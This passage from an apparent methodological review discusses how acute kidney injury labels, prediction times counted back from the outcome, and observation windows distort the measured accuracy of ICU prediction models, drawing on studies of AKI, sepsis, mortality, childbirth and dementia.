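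The counts also depend on how Lyu and colleagues cleaned the labels. They joined AKI events up to 24 hours apart and discarded any that lasted less than four hours. Suppose the man's old creatinine of 0.7 were missing from the database. He would meet the criteria for AKI by urine output from hour 36 to hour 42, and by creatinine at hour 60. The program would join these events, which are 18 hours apart, and count him as having AKI throughout. Lyu and colleagues also used the lowest creatinine from the whole stay, including later results, as the baseline. This can create false cases, as a similar baseline did in Montreal.

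It is still unknown how including urine output in the definition affects accuracy. With the full criteria, the best model of Lyu and colleagues, a set of gradient-boosted trees for different periods of the stay, reached an AUPRC of 0.657. An LSTM, a neural network that reads the record as a sequence, reached 0.626. They report no matching score for models trained on creatinine-only labels. Scores from other studies can't be substituted, because the AUPRC rises with the frequency of the outcome, and including urine output triples that frequency. A fair experiment would train the same algorithm on both sets of labels, test each model against both, and check how much of any gain comes from using urine output to predict a label partly defined by it.

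All three models in *Systematic review of externally validated machine learning models*, which covers general hospital patients, predict AKI defined by creatinine alone. *A machine-learning-derived online prediction model based on inflammatory and nutritional composite indicators* (2026), for patients with sepsis and the cancer multiple myeloma, drops the urine-output criterion because urine records were often incomplete and diuretics distorted them. *Analysis of risk factors for acute kidney injury in fulminant myocarditis* (2026) drops it for similar reasons. *Predictive model for acute kidney injury in critical patients with pulmonary embolism* (2026) keeps it. Leaving out an unreliable measurement is defensible, but the resulting model predicts only a rise in creatinine, so a low predicted risk does not mean the kidneys will stay healthy.

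### Patients nobody tested

Patients can only meet the creatinine criteria if someone measures their creatinine. If the laboratory had not measured the man's creatinine at hour 60, his results would have been 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. With a baseline of 1.1 and no urine data, he would be labelled a control. "No AKI recorded" can therefore mean either that the kidneys were well or that nobody checked at the right time.

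These errors are unevenly distributed because doctors order more tests for patients they are worried about. In an invented group of 1,000 patients, 200 have AKI. Half of the group have daily blood tests and half have few, and each half contains 100 of the patients with AKI. Daily testing finds 90 of its 100 cases and sparse testing finds 20. The labels show AKI in 18% of the first half and 4% of the second. A model given each patient's testing frequency will learn to predict 4.5 times the risk for the first half, although the true risk is the same in both. It will also score well, because the labels used to evaluate it contain the same error.

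Lyu and colleagues gave their models the timing and frequency of past measurements, which are common predictors of this kind. These can be informative because doctors order more tests when they are worried, and their worry is often justified. But a model that relies on them may fail in a hospital with a different testing routine. The researchers excluded patients whose AKI status they could never establish, which removes the worst cases of missing data but does not help with a patient who had one blood test a day when three would have shown a rise.

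Diagnosis codes can miss further cases, because a doctor has to notice the AKI and record it. Cerda and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 4 million hospital stays of US veterans from 2008 to 2017, in which 21.3% of patients met the creatinine criteria but only 13.9% had a code for AKI. Over those years the share with a code rose from 8.6% to 18.7%, while the share that met the criteria stayed stable. A model trained on the early codes would therefore seem to underestimate risk in the later years.

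One solution is to allow answers other than yes and no. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning from hospital records, includes the question of whether an ICU patient developed AKI within 48 hours after a CT scan. The possible answers are yes, no, insufficient data and medically ambiguous. Researchers who build a training set could label patients the same way, then report how the results change when they exclude the uncertain patients or count them as having AKI.

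### Patients whom treatment protected

Other controls would have developed AKI without treatment. Low urine output is both a warning sign of AKI and a common reason to give fluids or diuretics. Monard and colleagues cite trials in which kidney-protective care, such as avoiding toxic drugs and closely monitoring blood pressure and fluids, reduced AKI in selected high-risk patients after surgery. If a hospital does this well, many of its high-risk patients will be labelled "no" for AKI in the data.

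Treatment can also change the label without helping the kidneys. In a small trial described by Monard and colleagues, urine output rose more often after 500 ml of fluid than with observation alone. The effect was modest and brief, and it was uncertain whether the kidneys benefited. Even so, a few extra millilitres at the right hour can be enough to make a patient a control who would otherwise have been a case by the urine criterion.

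van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, call the output of a model that ignores treatment a risk "under current care", meaning the care that patients received in the training data. Their best-known example is a model that predicted death from pneumonia, which was meant to show which patients could safely stay at home. It gave patients with asthma a low risk, probably because hospitals had treated them intensively. Sending them home on the strength of that prediction would have removed the treatment that kept their risk low.

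The same can happen with AKI. Suppose that, in some group of patients, 40% would develop AKI without protective care and 20% with it, and that 80% of them received it. The records show AKI in

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24%

of the group, and a well-calibrated model will report 24%. A doctor who takes this as a reason to withhold the care exposes the patient to a risk of 40%.

Adding the treatment as a predictor can fail to solve this problem. Van Geloven and colleagues show why with a New Zealand model of heart disease and stroke. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, the model gives a five-year risk of 15%. Changing the medication entry to "no" lowers the predicted risk to 11%, but stopping the drug would not protect her. People who take it tend to have had high blood pressure for longer, and the model does not include that history. In an AKI model, fluids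 and diuretics could look harmful for the same reason. Training only on untreated patients has a similar flaw, because doctors had reasons not to treat them.

van Geloven and colleagues recommend estimating the risk under each treatment option separately. This requires data on who received what and why, and assumptions about cause and effect that the data alone cannot confirm. A risk under current care can still be useful for telling staff whom to examine first, as long as they go on treating patients as before. It is a poor basis for deciding who can do without treatment.

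### The KDIGO 2026 draft

The definition of AKI may soon change. In 2026, KDIGO released a draft of its first major update since 2012 and invited public comment until 11 May. By early December, it had not announced a final version.

The draft defines AKI as one or more abnormalities of kidney function or structure that arose, or that doctors presume arose, within up to seven days, in what KDIGO calls "the appropriate clinical context". Function still means creatinine and urine output. The draft adds structure, which includes biomarkers, substances in blood or urine that indicate damage to kidney tissue. *Acute‑on‑chronic kidney disease (AoCKD)* (Soliman, Soliman and colleagues, 2026) summarises the draft as counting biomarkers where researchers have validated them. The draft also suggests using cystatin C, another waste marker in the blood, when creatinine is less accurate, such as when a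 patient has lost a lot of muscle. KDIGO grades this as a weak recommendation based on moderate evidence. The fixed order for choosing an adult's baseline would apply to both cystatin C and creatinine.

Old records rarely contain the new biomarkers, so a program can apply only part of the new definition to them. Patients with AKI by creatinine or urine output would mostly remain cases, but the controls would include some patients with tissue damage that nobody measured. *Subclinical and clinical acute kidney injury share similar urinary peptide signatures* describes a 2020 proposal to classify patients with a positive biomarker but no rise in creatinine as stage 1S. Cerda and colleagues cite a biopsy study of deceased kidney donors, in which 49% of those with severe damage to the kidney tubules did not meet the creatinine criteria. Donors are not typical ICU patients, but the figure shows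 how often creatinine can miss severe tissue damage.

Another invented example shows how changing the definition affects a model's scores. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have AKI by creatinine or urine output, and another 80 have only a positive biomarker. A model raises 300 alerts, 140 for the first group and 40 for the second. Under the old definition, its positive predictive value is 140/300, or 47%, and its sensitivity is 140/200, or 70%. Counting the second group as AKI, as the new definition does, raises the positive predictive value of the same alerts to 180/300, or 60%, but lowers the sensitivity to 180/280, or 64%.

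Onset times would also change, because biomarkers can rise before creatinine does. If the invented man tested positive at hour 20, a study that predicts from hour 24 would have to exclude him as already ill, whereas in an old record without the test he would stay in and count as a new case of AKI. The tests can also be wrong. Monard and colleagues point out that sepsis can raise some biomarkers without kidney injury, and that very concentrated urine can produce a false positive.

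Using cystatin C instead of creatinine to define AKI would add the label to some patients and remove it from others. *Development and Validation of a Cystatin C-based Staging of AKI* converts the KDIGO creatinine stages into cystatin C stages by matching the risk of death within 14 days in 9,424 critically ill patients in Sweden. Stage 1, for instance, begins at 1.4 times baseline cystatin C rather than 1.5 times baseline creatinine. AKI was 11% more common with the new stages. Patients who had AKI only by cystatin C had a higher risk of death (1.36 times), while those who had it only by creatinine had a lower one (0.71 times). This suggests that creatinine labels miss some seriously ill patients and include others who are less ill, and neither group can be identified from records without cystatin C.

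The draft's phrase about clinical context is hard to turn into code. A doctor may decide that a dehydrated patient's low urine output is a healthy response, but a program that has only the urine volumes would also need notes, fluid records or later results to identify such cases.

Newer records will contain more biomarkers, but probably not for every patient. If doctors order the tests mainly for patients they already suspect of having AKI, untested patients will again be counted as controls. A database that spans the change would also show a jump in AKI when hospitals adopt the tests, much as the veterans' codes rose while their creatinine results stayed stable. Until then, researchers who train on older records can call their outcome "AKI by creatinine and urine output", which will remain accurate whatever the final guideline says.

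## Counting back from the outcome or forward from admission

Once researchers have labelled the patients and dated each onset, they still have to decide when in each stay the model makes its prediction. They can count forward from something that happens to every patient, such as admission to the unit, and predict at hour 24 or every 12 hours. This prediction time is *outcome-independent*, because it would be the same whatever happened to the patient later. Or they can count back from the onset by, say, 12 hours. This prediction time is *outcome-dependent*, and clinicians could not have identified it at the time because the onset had not yet happened.

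Counting back needs an extra rule for controls, who have no onset to count from. Some researchers give each control a random time during the stay, and others use the discharge or the last measurement. Lauritsen and colleagues found both rules in earlier work on sepsis. They call records lined up by admission "left-aligned" and records lined up by the outcome "right-aligned". By their classification, all 19 earlier studies they reviewed used right alignment, and only two also used left alignment.

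There are also several ways to count forward from admission. Kate and Pearce note in *A continual prediction model for inpatient acute kidney injury* that earlier AKI models made one prediction at a fixed time, such as 24 or 48 hours after admission, although AKI can begin at any point in a stay of many days. Their own model predicts repeatedly. The first prediction can also be delayed until certain data are available. In *Prospective and external evaluation of an AI model* (2026), an AKI model for intensive care made its first prediction when both a creatinine result and urine output were available, on average 9 hours after admission to the unit. That time varies between patients, but it doesn't depend on whether they later develop AKI.

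### Why counting back makes the task easier

The invented patient's onset comes at hour 60 if it is defined by creatinine alone, with his first value as the baseline. Counting back six hours gives one row, with a prediction time of hour 54. Its 24-hour observation window includes a creatinine of 1.3 mg/dL and 12 hours of low urine output. The 12-hourly schedule produces the same row and also one at hour 30, when his creatinine was 1.2 mg/dL and his urine output was still normal. Counting back leaves out the hour-30 row and keeps the one with the clearest warning signs.

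A woman arrives with low blood pressure, recovers and leaves the unit at hour 90 without AKI. If the researchers count back six hours from her discharge, her prediction time is hour 84. By then her blood pressure is steady, and staff have stopped her infusions. The model therefore learns to distinguish patients who are about to develop AKI from patients who are about to leave. In use, it would also have to assess her at hour 10, when she looked much more like a patient about to develop AKI.

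A small invented calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a warning sign is present in 60% of cases in the 12 hours before onset and in 30% of cases in the 12 hours before that. Among controls, it is present in 10% of all hours but only 3% of the hours just before discharge. For a yes-or-no sign, the AUROC is

(1 + share of cases with the sign − share of controls with the sign) / 2.

For the same patients and the same sign, counting back from onset and discharge gives (1 + 0.60 − 0.03) / 2 = 0.785, while sampling all hours with a 24-hour prediction window gives (1 + 0.45 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.675.

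Choosing a random time for each control removes part of this advantage, because it includes some of their bad hours. But the data still include cases only at a fixed time before onset. At hour 54, staff cannot know that the man's onset is six hours away, so they would have to run the model throughout his stay, including at hours its developers never tested.

Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal bias in case-control design*, call the resulting error temporal bias. They describe patients as moving along a path from health to disease, and counting back samples only the part near the end. Such sampling also undermines a common claim about how far ahead a model can detect an event. If a model can tell people six months before a heart attack from healthy people, its developers may say that it detects heart attacks six months in advance. But if those people's risk was equally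 high throughout the year before the attack, the model would have raised the same alarm at eleven months. The problem does not affect predictors that never change, such as genes.

Sometimes the list of predictors shows that researchers counted back from the outcome. Sherman, Gurm and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction*, point to a published sepsis model for intensive care that used length of stay as a predictor, although length of stay is not known until the stay ends.

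### Death and low potassium in intensive care

Sherman and colleagues tested the two designs on MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston database. They predicted death in hospital and low blood potassium (below 3.5 millimoles per litre). For death, they used 49,909 adult admissions, of which 5,244 ended in death. Each row of data summarised the preceding 12 hours in 1,222 predictors. They used a simple linear algorithm throughout and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the admissions into training and test sets.

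For death, the first experiment made one prediction per admission. The forward version made it 12 hours after admission, and the backward version made it 24 hours before death or discharge. A second experiment made one prediction a day throughout the stay, counting the days either forward from admission or back from the end of the stay. In this daily version, each patient counted once in the AUROC, as positive if any of the daily predictions exceeded the threshold.

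| Task | Training rows | Test rows | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, one prediction per stay | Counted back | Counted back | 0.963 |
| Death, daily predictions | Counted back | Forward from admission | 0.831 |
| Death, daily predictions | Forward from admission | Forward from admission | 0.882 |
| Low potassium | Counted back | Counted back | 0.897 |
| Low potassium | Counted back | Forward from admission | 0.740 |
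| Low potassium | Forward from admission | Forward from admission | 0.829 |

The death model scores of 0.963 and 0.831 come from the single-prediction model and the daily model respectively, so the difference of 0.13 can't be attributed to realistic testing alone. Sherman and colleagues plot the single-prediction model's score on forward rows without printing the number, and describe it as significantly worse than 0.963. Some of that drop occurs because death is harder to predict twelve hours after admission, when many of the patients who will die still have days to live.

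With daily predictions, the backward rows came from the whole stay and the high score disappeared. The model trained on them did no better on backward test rows than on forward ones. Sherman and colleagues suspect that the single-prediction model scored so well because its test contained only the easiest windows, those just before death or discharge. On this evidence, the problem comes more from testing only the hours near the end of the stay than from counting backward.

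The potassium results need more caution. The researchers counted back 12 hours from every potassium test, whether the result was low or normal, so the contrast between dying and going home does not apply. In a further experiment, they predicted the result when staff ordered the test. The AUROC was only 0.738, compared with 0.897 from 12 hours earlier, and they don't explain why it was lower even though the predictors were more recent and the labels came from nearly the same set of results.

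For the forward potassium score, the researchers used the last known result as the label when nobody measured potassium in the 12-hour prediction window. That result could already be among the predictors, which would make the label easy to guess. Some of the forward-trained model's advantage, 0.829 against 0.740, may therefore come from learning to repeat the last value. The death experiment doesn't have this problem because hospital staff always know whether a patient is alive.

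Sherman and colleagues also show that counting forward with a row for every day makes the model learn mostly from long stays, because a patient who stays for two months supplies many more rows than one who stays for three days. Drawing six rows at random from each admission raised the AUROC for death from 0.882 to 0.900. A model trained only on the first prediction, at hour 12, reached an AUROC of 0.821 when they applied it throughout the stay, so an admission score is a poor substitute for a model that staff will consult every day.

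### Childbirth predicted from insurance claims

The experiment by Yuan and colleagues isolates the choice of prediction time better than any hospital study here. They predicted childbirth, which has little to do with intensive care but is useful because its warning signs begin at a known time. There are none ten months before a birth and many by three months before.

They used insurance claims for 30,000 women who gave birth between February and December 2015 and 30,000 women of similar age and postcode who did not give birth that year. For every woman they prepared two sets of predictors. The backward set was one month of claims from three months before the birth, or before a matched date for controls. The forward set was her claims from January 2015. They then ran three studies:

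- They trained and tested on the backward set.
- They trained on the backward set and tested on the forward set.
- They trained and tested on the forward set.

Accuracy was highest in the study that used only the backward set and fell sharply when the same kind of model was tested on the January claims. Models trained and tested on January claims had accuracy between the two. Half of the women were cases in every version, so outcome frequency cannot explain the difference.

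Most of the collapse came from missed births. In January, a woman who will give birth in November is not yet pregnant. The backward-trained model's training data included future mothers only in late pregnancy, so it classified such a woman as a control with high confidence. The forward-trained model's predictions were less certain, which is appropriate because no one can tell in January whether she will give birth in November.

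Yuan and colleagues compared logistic regression, which adds up weighted predictors, with a more complex recurrent neural network, which reads the claims in order. The network performed better when both training and testing counted back from the outcome. It performed worse than logistic regression when the backward-trained models were tested on January claims, because it had more thoroughly learned the artificial task of predicting from windows counted back from the outcome.

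Childbirth is an extreme case, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, because its signs appear so abruptly. Kidney injury often develops over a day or two, and some patients are at high risk from the moment they arrive, so counting back should usually do less harm. Their other example, a more gradual change, comes from a study of heart attacks that measured lipoprotein(a), a blood protein, in patients only at the time of the attack. Yuan and colleagues simulated what the study would have found had it measured them at random times as their levels moved from healthy to the final value. When the simulated change was gradual, the link to heart attacks shrank to between 17% and 64% of the published size, depending on the assumed path. The true paths are unknown, so these figures show a range of possibilities and cannot be used to correct the published result.

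### Sepsis on general wards

Lauritsen and colleagues compared the designs on sepsis, which develops more like AKI. In their backward design, which they call fixed time to onset, the model made predictions 12 hours before onset for cases and at a random time for controls, which gave one case for every 15 controls. Their forward design, which they call sliding windows, used the six-hourly rows, with one case for every 750 controls.

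The backward design raised the best AUROC from 0.756 to 0.906. The results for the separate algorithms are more surprising:

| Algorithm | AUROC, fixed time before onset | AUROC, sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| Extra trees | 0.906 | 0.566 |
| Random forest | 0.860 | 0.612 |
| LightGBM | 0.815 | 0.624 |
| XGBoost | 0.777 | 0.756 |
| Logistic regression | 0.752 | 0.703 |

Extra trees and random forests average the predictions of many decision trees, while LightGBM and XGBoost are versions of gradient boosting. The ranking of the algorithms almost reversed between the backward design and sliding windows. Extra trees fell from first to last and did little better than guessing with sliding windows, while XGBoost lost only 0.02. A team that chose its algorithm with a backward test would have picked the worst of the five for a system that runs every six hours. The ranking may have changed partly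 because cases were rare among the sliding windows, since some algorithms learn poorly from so few positive examples.

The AUPRC fell even further, from 0.466 to 0.007, but much of this drop is due to the lower proportion of cases. Random guessing would score about 0.06 with one case per 15 controls and about 0.001 with one per 750. The best models scored roughly seven times as high as guessing at the first ratio and five times as high at the second.

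The models also differed in what they had learned. Lauritsen and colleagues estimated how much each predictor raised or lowered each prediction. In the backward model, high oxygen saturation raised the predicted risk of sepsis, even though well-oxygenated patients are normally healthier. The sliding-window model and the two other forward models resembled one another and showed a different pattern. All four models drew on the same admissions, so the researchers suspect that the sampling of the windows created the false link. A doctor could not have detected this link from the AUROC of 0.906 alone.

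Unlike Sherman and Yuan, Lauritsen and colleagues tested each model only on rows from its own design. Their results show how far apart the two scores can be, but not how the backward model would perform if a hospital ran it every six hours.

### Predictions a year or more ahead

Two comparisons with longer horizons had more mixed results. Major, Jethani and Aphinyanaphongs (2020), in *Estimating real-world performance of a predictive model*, predicted death or a move to hospice care within a year of admission to a New York hospital. Their backward design started from each patient's death, or a survivor's last contact with the hospital, and kept the one admission closest to 12 months earlier. Their forward design followed every eligible admission from its first day. From 98,946 admissions between 2013 and 2016, the backward design kept 23,579 and the forward design kept 92,148.

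The two models had similar AUROCs, 0.895 (backward) and 0.905 (forward), on a random test set drawn from the same design as the training data. When both were applied to the same 17,868 admissions from 2017, the backward model's AUROC dropped to 0.832 and the forward model's to 0.883. The AUPRC was 0.416 for the backward model and 0.565 for the forward one. The backward design had produced a weaker model, and a test set built the same way did not reveal the weakness.

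The backward model's worse results in 2017 may not be due entirely to its design. The forward model trained on 57,747 admissions and the backward model on 12,272, and Major and colleagues credit the larger sample for the forward model's better results. Training the forward model on a set the same size as the backward one would have separated the effect of design from that of sample size. The 2017 set is also less realistic than it sounds, because it leaves out the 39% of that year's admissions without a known outcome a year later.

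Counting back had another side effect in their data. Deaths were spread fairly evenly over the four years, but survivors' last contacts were mostly recent, because people tend to keep using the same hospital. The controls therefore came from later years than the cases, and a model could wrongly treat changes in drugs or coding between those years as signs of survival.

Reps, Ryan and colleagues found in *Design matters in patient-level prediction* that counting back can leave a model's ranking of patients almost unchanged. They rebuilt two published models, one for dementia and one for type 2 diabetes, using US insurance claims. The originals used a case-control design, in which researchers take people at the date of diagnosis, add a chosen number of controls for each and look back from that date. They also built forward versions that started from an ordinary visit to a doctor and counted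 diagnoses over the next three years. They tested all four models on later visits, using the same forward rule.

| | AUROC on its own design | AUROC on later visits | Average predicted risk | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia, case-control | 0.657 | 0.560 | 23.95% | 0.84% |
| Dementia, forward | 0.944 | 0.897 | 0.70% | 0.84% |
| Diabetes, case-control | 0.833 | 0.733 | 7.7% | 2.8% |
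| Diabetes, forward | 0.742 | 0.727 | 1.6% | 2.8% |

For diabetes, the case-control model ranked later patients as well as the forward model did. But its developers would have expected a ranking score of 0.833 and got 0.733. One of the model's predictors was sugar in the urine, which may be a symptom of undiagnosed diabetes.

The gap for dementia is large because the original researchers had matched each case to controls of the same age and sex, so the model could not use age, the strongest risk factor, to tell cases from controls. Among people of similar age, the gap mostly closes. At ages 70 to 74, the AUROC was 0.642 for the case-control model and 0.666 for the forward model. Researchers who match AKI controls to cases by age or severity of illness will lose those predictors in the same way.

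Both case-control models greatly overestimated risk, because the researchers had chosen how many controls to include. About 24% of the people in the dementia training set had dementia, and the model reproduced that share. If controls are a random sample of people without the disease, a correction is straightforward. Convert the predicted risk *p* to odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), and multiply by the true odds of the disease divided by the odds in the training set. For a prediction of 23.95%, this gives

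0.315 × (0.0085 / 0.311) = 0.0086,

or a risk of about 0.9%, close to the observed 0.84%. The correction does not change the ranking, so it cannot restore age to the dementia model or repair a model that has learned from the wrong hours.

### AKI models that cut the record before onset

This report has no experiment of this kind for AKI in intensive care, but researchers do count back when they build AKI models. *Health Care Analytics With Time-Invariant and Time-Variant Feature Importance* describes a neural network trained on 20,732 hospital admissions with 911 episodes of AKI. For cases, the model used laboratory results from more than 48 hours before onset. For controls, the reference point was the last creatinine test in hospital, which for many patients would fall shortly before discharge. The developers intended the system for real-time use, but its AUROC of 0.81 does not measure how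 well it would work on a control's second or third day in hospital.

In a more recent example, *Causal-Transformer with Adaptive Mutation-Locking for Early Prediction of Acute Kidney Injury*, Nie, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network for irregularly timed measurements on 18,419 ICU patients from MIMIC-IV, all with stays of at least 48 hours. They defined cases by the full KDIGO criteria, including urine output. To prevent leakage, they ended each case's record 0, 6, 12, 18 or 24 hours before onset and trained a separate model for each interval.

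This cut is necessary because it keeps out treatments and test results from after the onset, such as dialysis or a further rise in creatinine. But the choice of where to cut also leaks information, because it requires already knowing when the onset occurs. By the full criteria, the invented man's onset comes at hour 36, so the 24-hour version ends his record at hour 12.

Nie and colleagues describe the cut for positive patients only and do not state where a control's record ends, a choice that would change the task. If controls' records run to discharge, they will usually be longer than those of cases, and a network that reads sequences could separate the groups partly by length. Nie and colleagues mention a 24-hour window when discussing network depth. Cutting every record to 24 hours would weaken that clue, but the task would still depend on which 24 hours were kept, because a control is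 recovering on the last day of the stay and may be sickest on the first. If a patient's onset comes at hour 10, the ICU record had not begun 24 hours earlier. The researchers do not explain whether such patients stay in the 24-hour test, so the five tests may not cover the same people.

| Distance from onset | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 0.887 | 0.767 |
| 6 hours | 0.847 | 0.707 |
| 12 hours | 0.810 | 0.655 |
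| 18 hours | 0.778 | 0.604 |
| 24 hours | 0.765 | 0.586 |

The steady decline is to be expected if signs of kidney trouble build up before onset, and it suggests that the model has learned a real signal. But each figure measures only how well the model picks out patients whom the researchers already know to be exactly 6, or exactly 24, hours from AKI. On a ward, the model would have to score patients 5, 20 and 70 hours from onset on the same scale as many who will never develop AKI.

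The new model also beat nine others at every distance from the outcome. All ten were tested under the same protocol, so the comparison is fair in one sense. But the ranking of the five algorithms in the Danish sepsis data nearly reversed, which is a reason to doubt that this ranking would hold under a different design. The researchers could check this without new data by running the finished models every six hours from admission on the held-out test patients.

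The idea that an outcome-dependent prediction time protects against leakage also appears outside AKI research. *Explainable machine learning model for in-hospital hypoglycemia risk* (2026) studies low blood sugar in hospital patients with a form of diabetes. The prediction time was the last normal glucose test before the first low one for cases, and a randomly chosen normal test for controls. The stated purpose was to reduce leakage from the outcome. This rule keeps the low result itself out of the predictors, but it places every case just before the event and controls anywhere in their stay.

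### When counting back is reasonable

Researchers who want to understand a disease rather than forecast it have good reason to count back. To learn how AKI develops, they can line up patients by onset and compare urine output or blood pressure 48, 24 and 12 hours before it. Sherman and colleagues accept this use and also allow counting back when selecting training data. An outcome such as sepsis may occur in one row out of several hundred, and a training set with a larger share of cases is faster to process and may help some algorithms. Yuan and colleagues add that when an outcome is rare or data are expensive, a case-control design lets researchers use every case they have.

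Researchers can get these benefits with less distortion in two ways. They can make rows counting forward from admission for every patient, keep all the rows labelled "yes" and discard a random share of the rest. Or they can count back from the outcome by a different random distance for each case, which Yuan and colleagues recommend provided the longest distance plus the observation window covers the whole change from health to disease. If AKI took three days to develop and the observation window were 24 hours, the longest distance would have to be at least two days. Both methods change the share of cases in the data, so the predicted risks need correcting afterwards.

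However researchers choose the training rows, Sherman and colleagues insist that test rows start from a point that does not depend on the outcome. Controls need as much care as cases. Onset matching gives each control a made-up onset drawn from those of the cases. This makes the two groups more alike, but the cases' prediction times are still set by an onset that has not yet happened.

The forward test also shows whether enriching the training data helped. In the Boston data it did not. For death, the model trained on backward rows scored 0.831, while the one trained on forward rows scored 0.882. The result could differ with another outcome or algorithm, as it did for diabetes.

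A prospective test runs the model on patients while they are still in hospital, so prediction times cannot be chosen by counting back from the outcome. *Prospective and external evaluation of an AI model* reports such a test for moderate and severe AKI in 329 ICU patients at three hospitals. The pooled AUROC was 0.876, and the model predicted 77% of cases with a mean lead time of 17 hours. Between 39% and 70% of positive predictions were correct, depending on the hospital. A high AUROC for AKI is therefore possible without counting back, at least in a small group of patients and for the more serious stages.

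## How far back the model looks

After choosing the prediction time, researchers decide how much of the earlier record the model may use. A *fixed* observation window covers the same hours of every stay, usually the first 24 or 48, and gives one prediction per patient. A *sliding* window keeps its length and moves with the prediction time, so a 12-hour window covers hours 12 to 24 for a prediction at hour 24 and hours 36 to 48 for one at hour 48. A *growing* window starts at admission and lengthens with the stay.

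Hourani, Jakubowska and Małyszko (2026) use a sliding window in *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time*. Every six hours, their model takes the previous 12 hours of data, skips a two-hour gap and predicts acute kidney injury in the 24 hours after that. They compared several arrangements and chose this one because it best fitted how often staff take measurements. However, the model looks back further than 12 hours, because its most influential predictors include the slope of creatinine over 72 hours and of heart rate over 48.

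Researchers rarely test how far back a model should look. *Assessment of prediction tasks and time window selection in temporal modeling* (Pungitore and Subbian) reviewed 92 studies that trained neural networks on time-stamped hospital records. Of these, 57 used a single set of window lengths, 23 compared several and 12 did not discuss lengths. In 43 studies, the length of the observation window varied with the patient's record. Researchers who explained their choice cited clinical relevance or the best score. Among the 17 studies of sepsis or bacteria in the blood, observation windows ranged from 3 to 72 hours.

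### From measurements to predictors

If researchers lay out a stay as a grid with one row per hour and one column per measurement, most of the cells are empty. In *Learning Patient Representations from Partial Observations through Reconstruction and Latent Prediction*, Krähenmann, Agostini and colleagues (2026) built such a grid from MIMIC-IV with 60 vital signs, laboratory tests and similar measurements, and only 15.6% of the cells held a value.

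Summary statistics reduce the problem. *FIR-LSTM* (Song, Patel and colleagues, 2025) predicts withdrawal symptoms in children coming off sedatives and opioids in intensive care. It divides the previous 24 hours into six blocks and computes the minimum, maximum, range, mean and number of measurements for each vital sign in each block. Other researchers add the rate of change, measured as the slope of a straight line fitted to the results.

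Some cells are still empty, and researchers handle them in different ways. Song and colleagues carry the last value forward for up to four hours. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the Impact of Medical Features and Risk Prediction*, insert a normal value if a patient has no result in the whole window. Hourani and colleagues leave the cell empty because their algorithm, a form of gradient-boosted trees, accepts missing values. Researchers can also add a missing-value indicator, a column that holds 1 if the measurement is absent and 0 if it is present. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) tests these indicators alone and combined with methods that fill the gaps.

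Suppose that at hour 48 the model predicts whether the invented patient will develop AKI, defined by creatinine alone. His onset is still 12 hours away, and the laboratory has not yet reported the result of his hour-48 blood sample.

| Predictor at hour 48 | Last 12 hours | Since admission |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine results (mg/dL) | None | 1.1 and 1.2 |
| Latest creatinine | Missing, or 1.2 if carried forward from hour 24 | 1.2 |
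| Creatinine slope | Missing | +0.1 per day |
| Number of creatinine results | 0 | 2 |
| Hours with urine below 35 ml | 6 of 12 | 12 of 48 |

The 12-hour window contains no creatinine result, because staff measure his creatinine only about once a day. With daily tests, a window has to be 48 hours long to guarantee the two results needed to calculate a slope. But the short window shows his recent kidney trouble more clearly, since his urine output was low for half of it and only a quarter of the time since admission. Neither window includes the creatinine result of 0.7 from three months earlier.

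Filling the gap in the short window with a normal creatinine of, say, 0.9 would make him look healthier than he has been at any time in the unit. Carrying 1.2 forward is closer to the truth but hides that the result is a day old. Researchers can add the number of hours since the last test as a predictor.

### What a longer window costs

A model that needs 48 hours of data cannot make a prediction before hour 48, and more than half of eICU stays are over by then. Researchers can run the model earlier on a partly empty window, but they then have to test those early predictions separately.

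Song and colleagues tried observation windows from 4 to 48 hours. The AUROC rose from 0.74 with four hours to 0.81 with 12, then stayed between 0.80 and 0.83. They chose 24 hours, which scored the same as 48 and let the model start a day sooner. Even 24 hours may be too late, because half of the children with withdrawal had their first episode within five hours of coming off the ventilator. If the 24 hours of data must all come after ventilation ends, as the design seems to require, the model misses most first episodes and can only predict later ones.

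A long window also mixes old states with new ones. A patient whose mean blood pressure rose from 60 on the first day to 80 on the second has the same two-day average as one whose pressure fell from 80 to 60, although only the latter is getting worse. Slopes and separate time blocks preserve the order of events but require more predictors.

A growing window also gives the model an indirect measure of how long the patient has been in the unit, even if that is not one of its predictors. As the window lengthens, the minimum can only fall, the maximum can only rise and the number of tests goes up. With one creatinine test a day, the test count is nearly the same as the length of stay so far. Staff know the length of stay too, so the model can legitimately use it, but its meaning depends on how quickly a hospital discharges people. Song and colleagues gave their model a count of the four-hour blocks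 that had already passed. When they shuffled this count among the test examples, the AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.77, so the model relied on elapsed time to some extent. Researchers who want to limit the effect can use tests per day instead of a running total, and include time since admission as a separate predictor.

### Whether more history helps

Pungitore and Subbian found 12 studies that lengthened the observation window and reported the AUROC, which rose in all 12. *A machine learning approach for predicting 72-hour mortality of hypothermic patients* reports the same pattern for windows of one to four hours.

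Results like these are hard to interpret if the window starts at admission, because a longer window then also means a later prediction. Krähenmann and colleagues took stays of at least 48 hours and gave their models only the first 6, 12, 24 or 48 hours to predict death, a stay of a week or more, and diagnoses. Cutting the data from 48 hours to six lowered the average AUROC by 0.055 to 0.077, depending on the model. The patients and labels were the same throughout, but the six-hour prediction was made 42 hours earlier, so the loss reflects both having less history and being further from the outcome.

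In *Actionwave*, Peng, Hobley and colleagues (2026) kept the prediction times, labels and patients fixed and changed only how far back the input went. Their inputs were continuous bedside monitor traces of signals such as the heart's electrical activity, so the windows lasted minutes.

| Setting and outcome | Shorter window | AUROC | Longer window | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, average of eight outcomes | 10 minutes | 0.606 | 60 minutes | 0.609 |
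| Intensive care, need for more breathing support | 10 minutes | 0.575 | 60 minutes | 0.593 |
| Surgery, low blood pressure | 5 minutes | 0.689 | 60 minutes | 0.727 |
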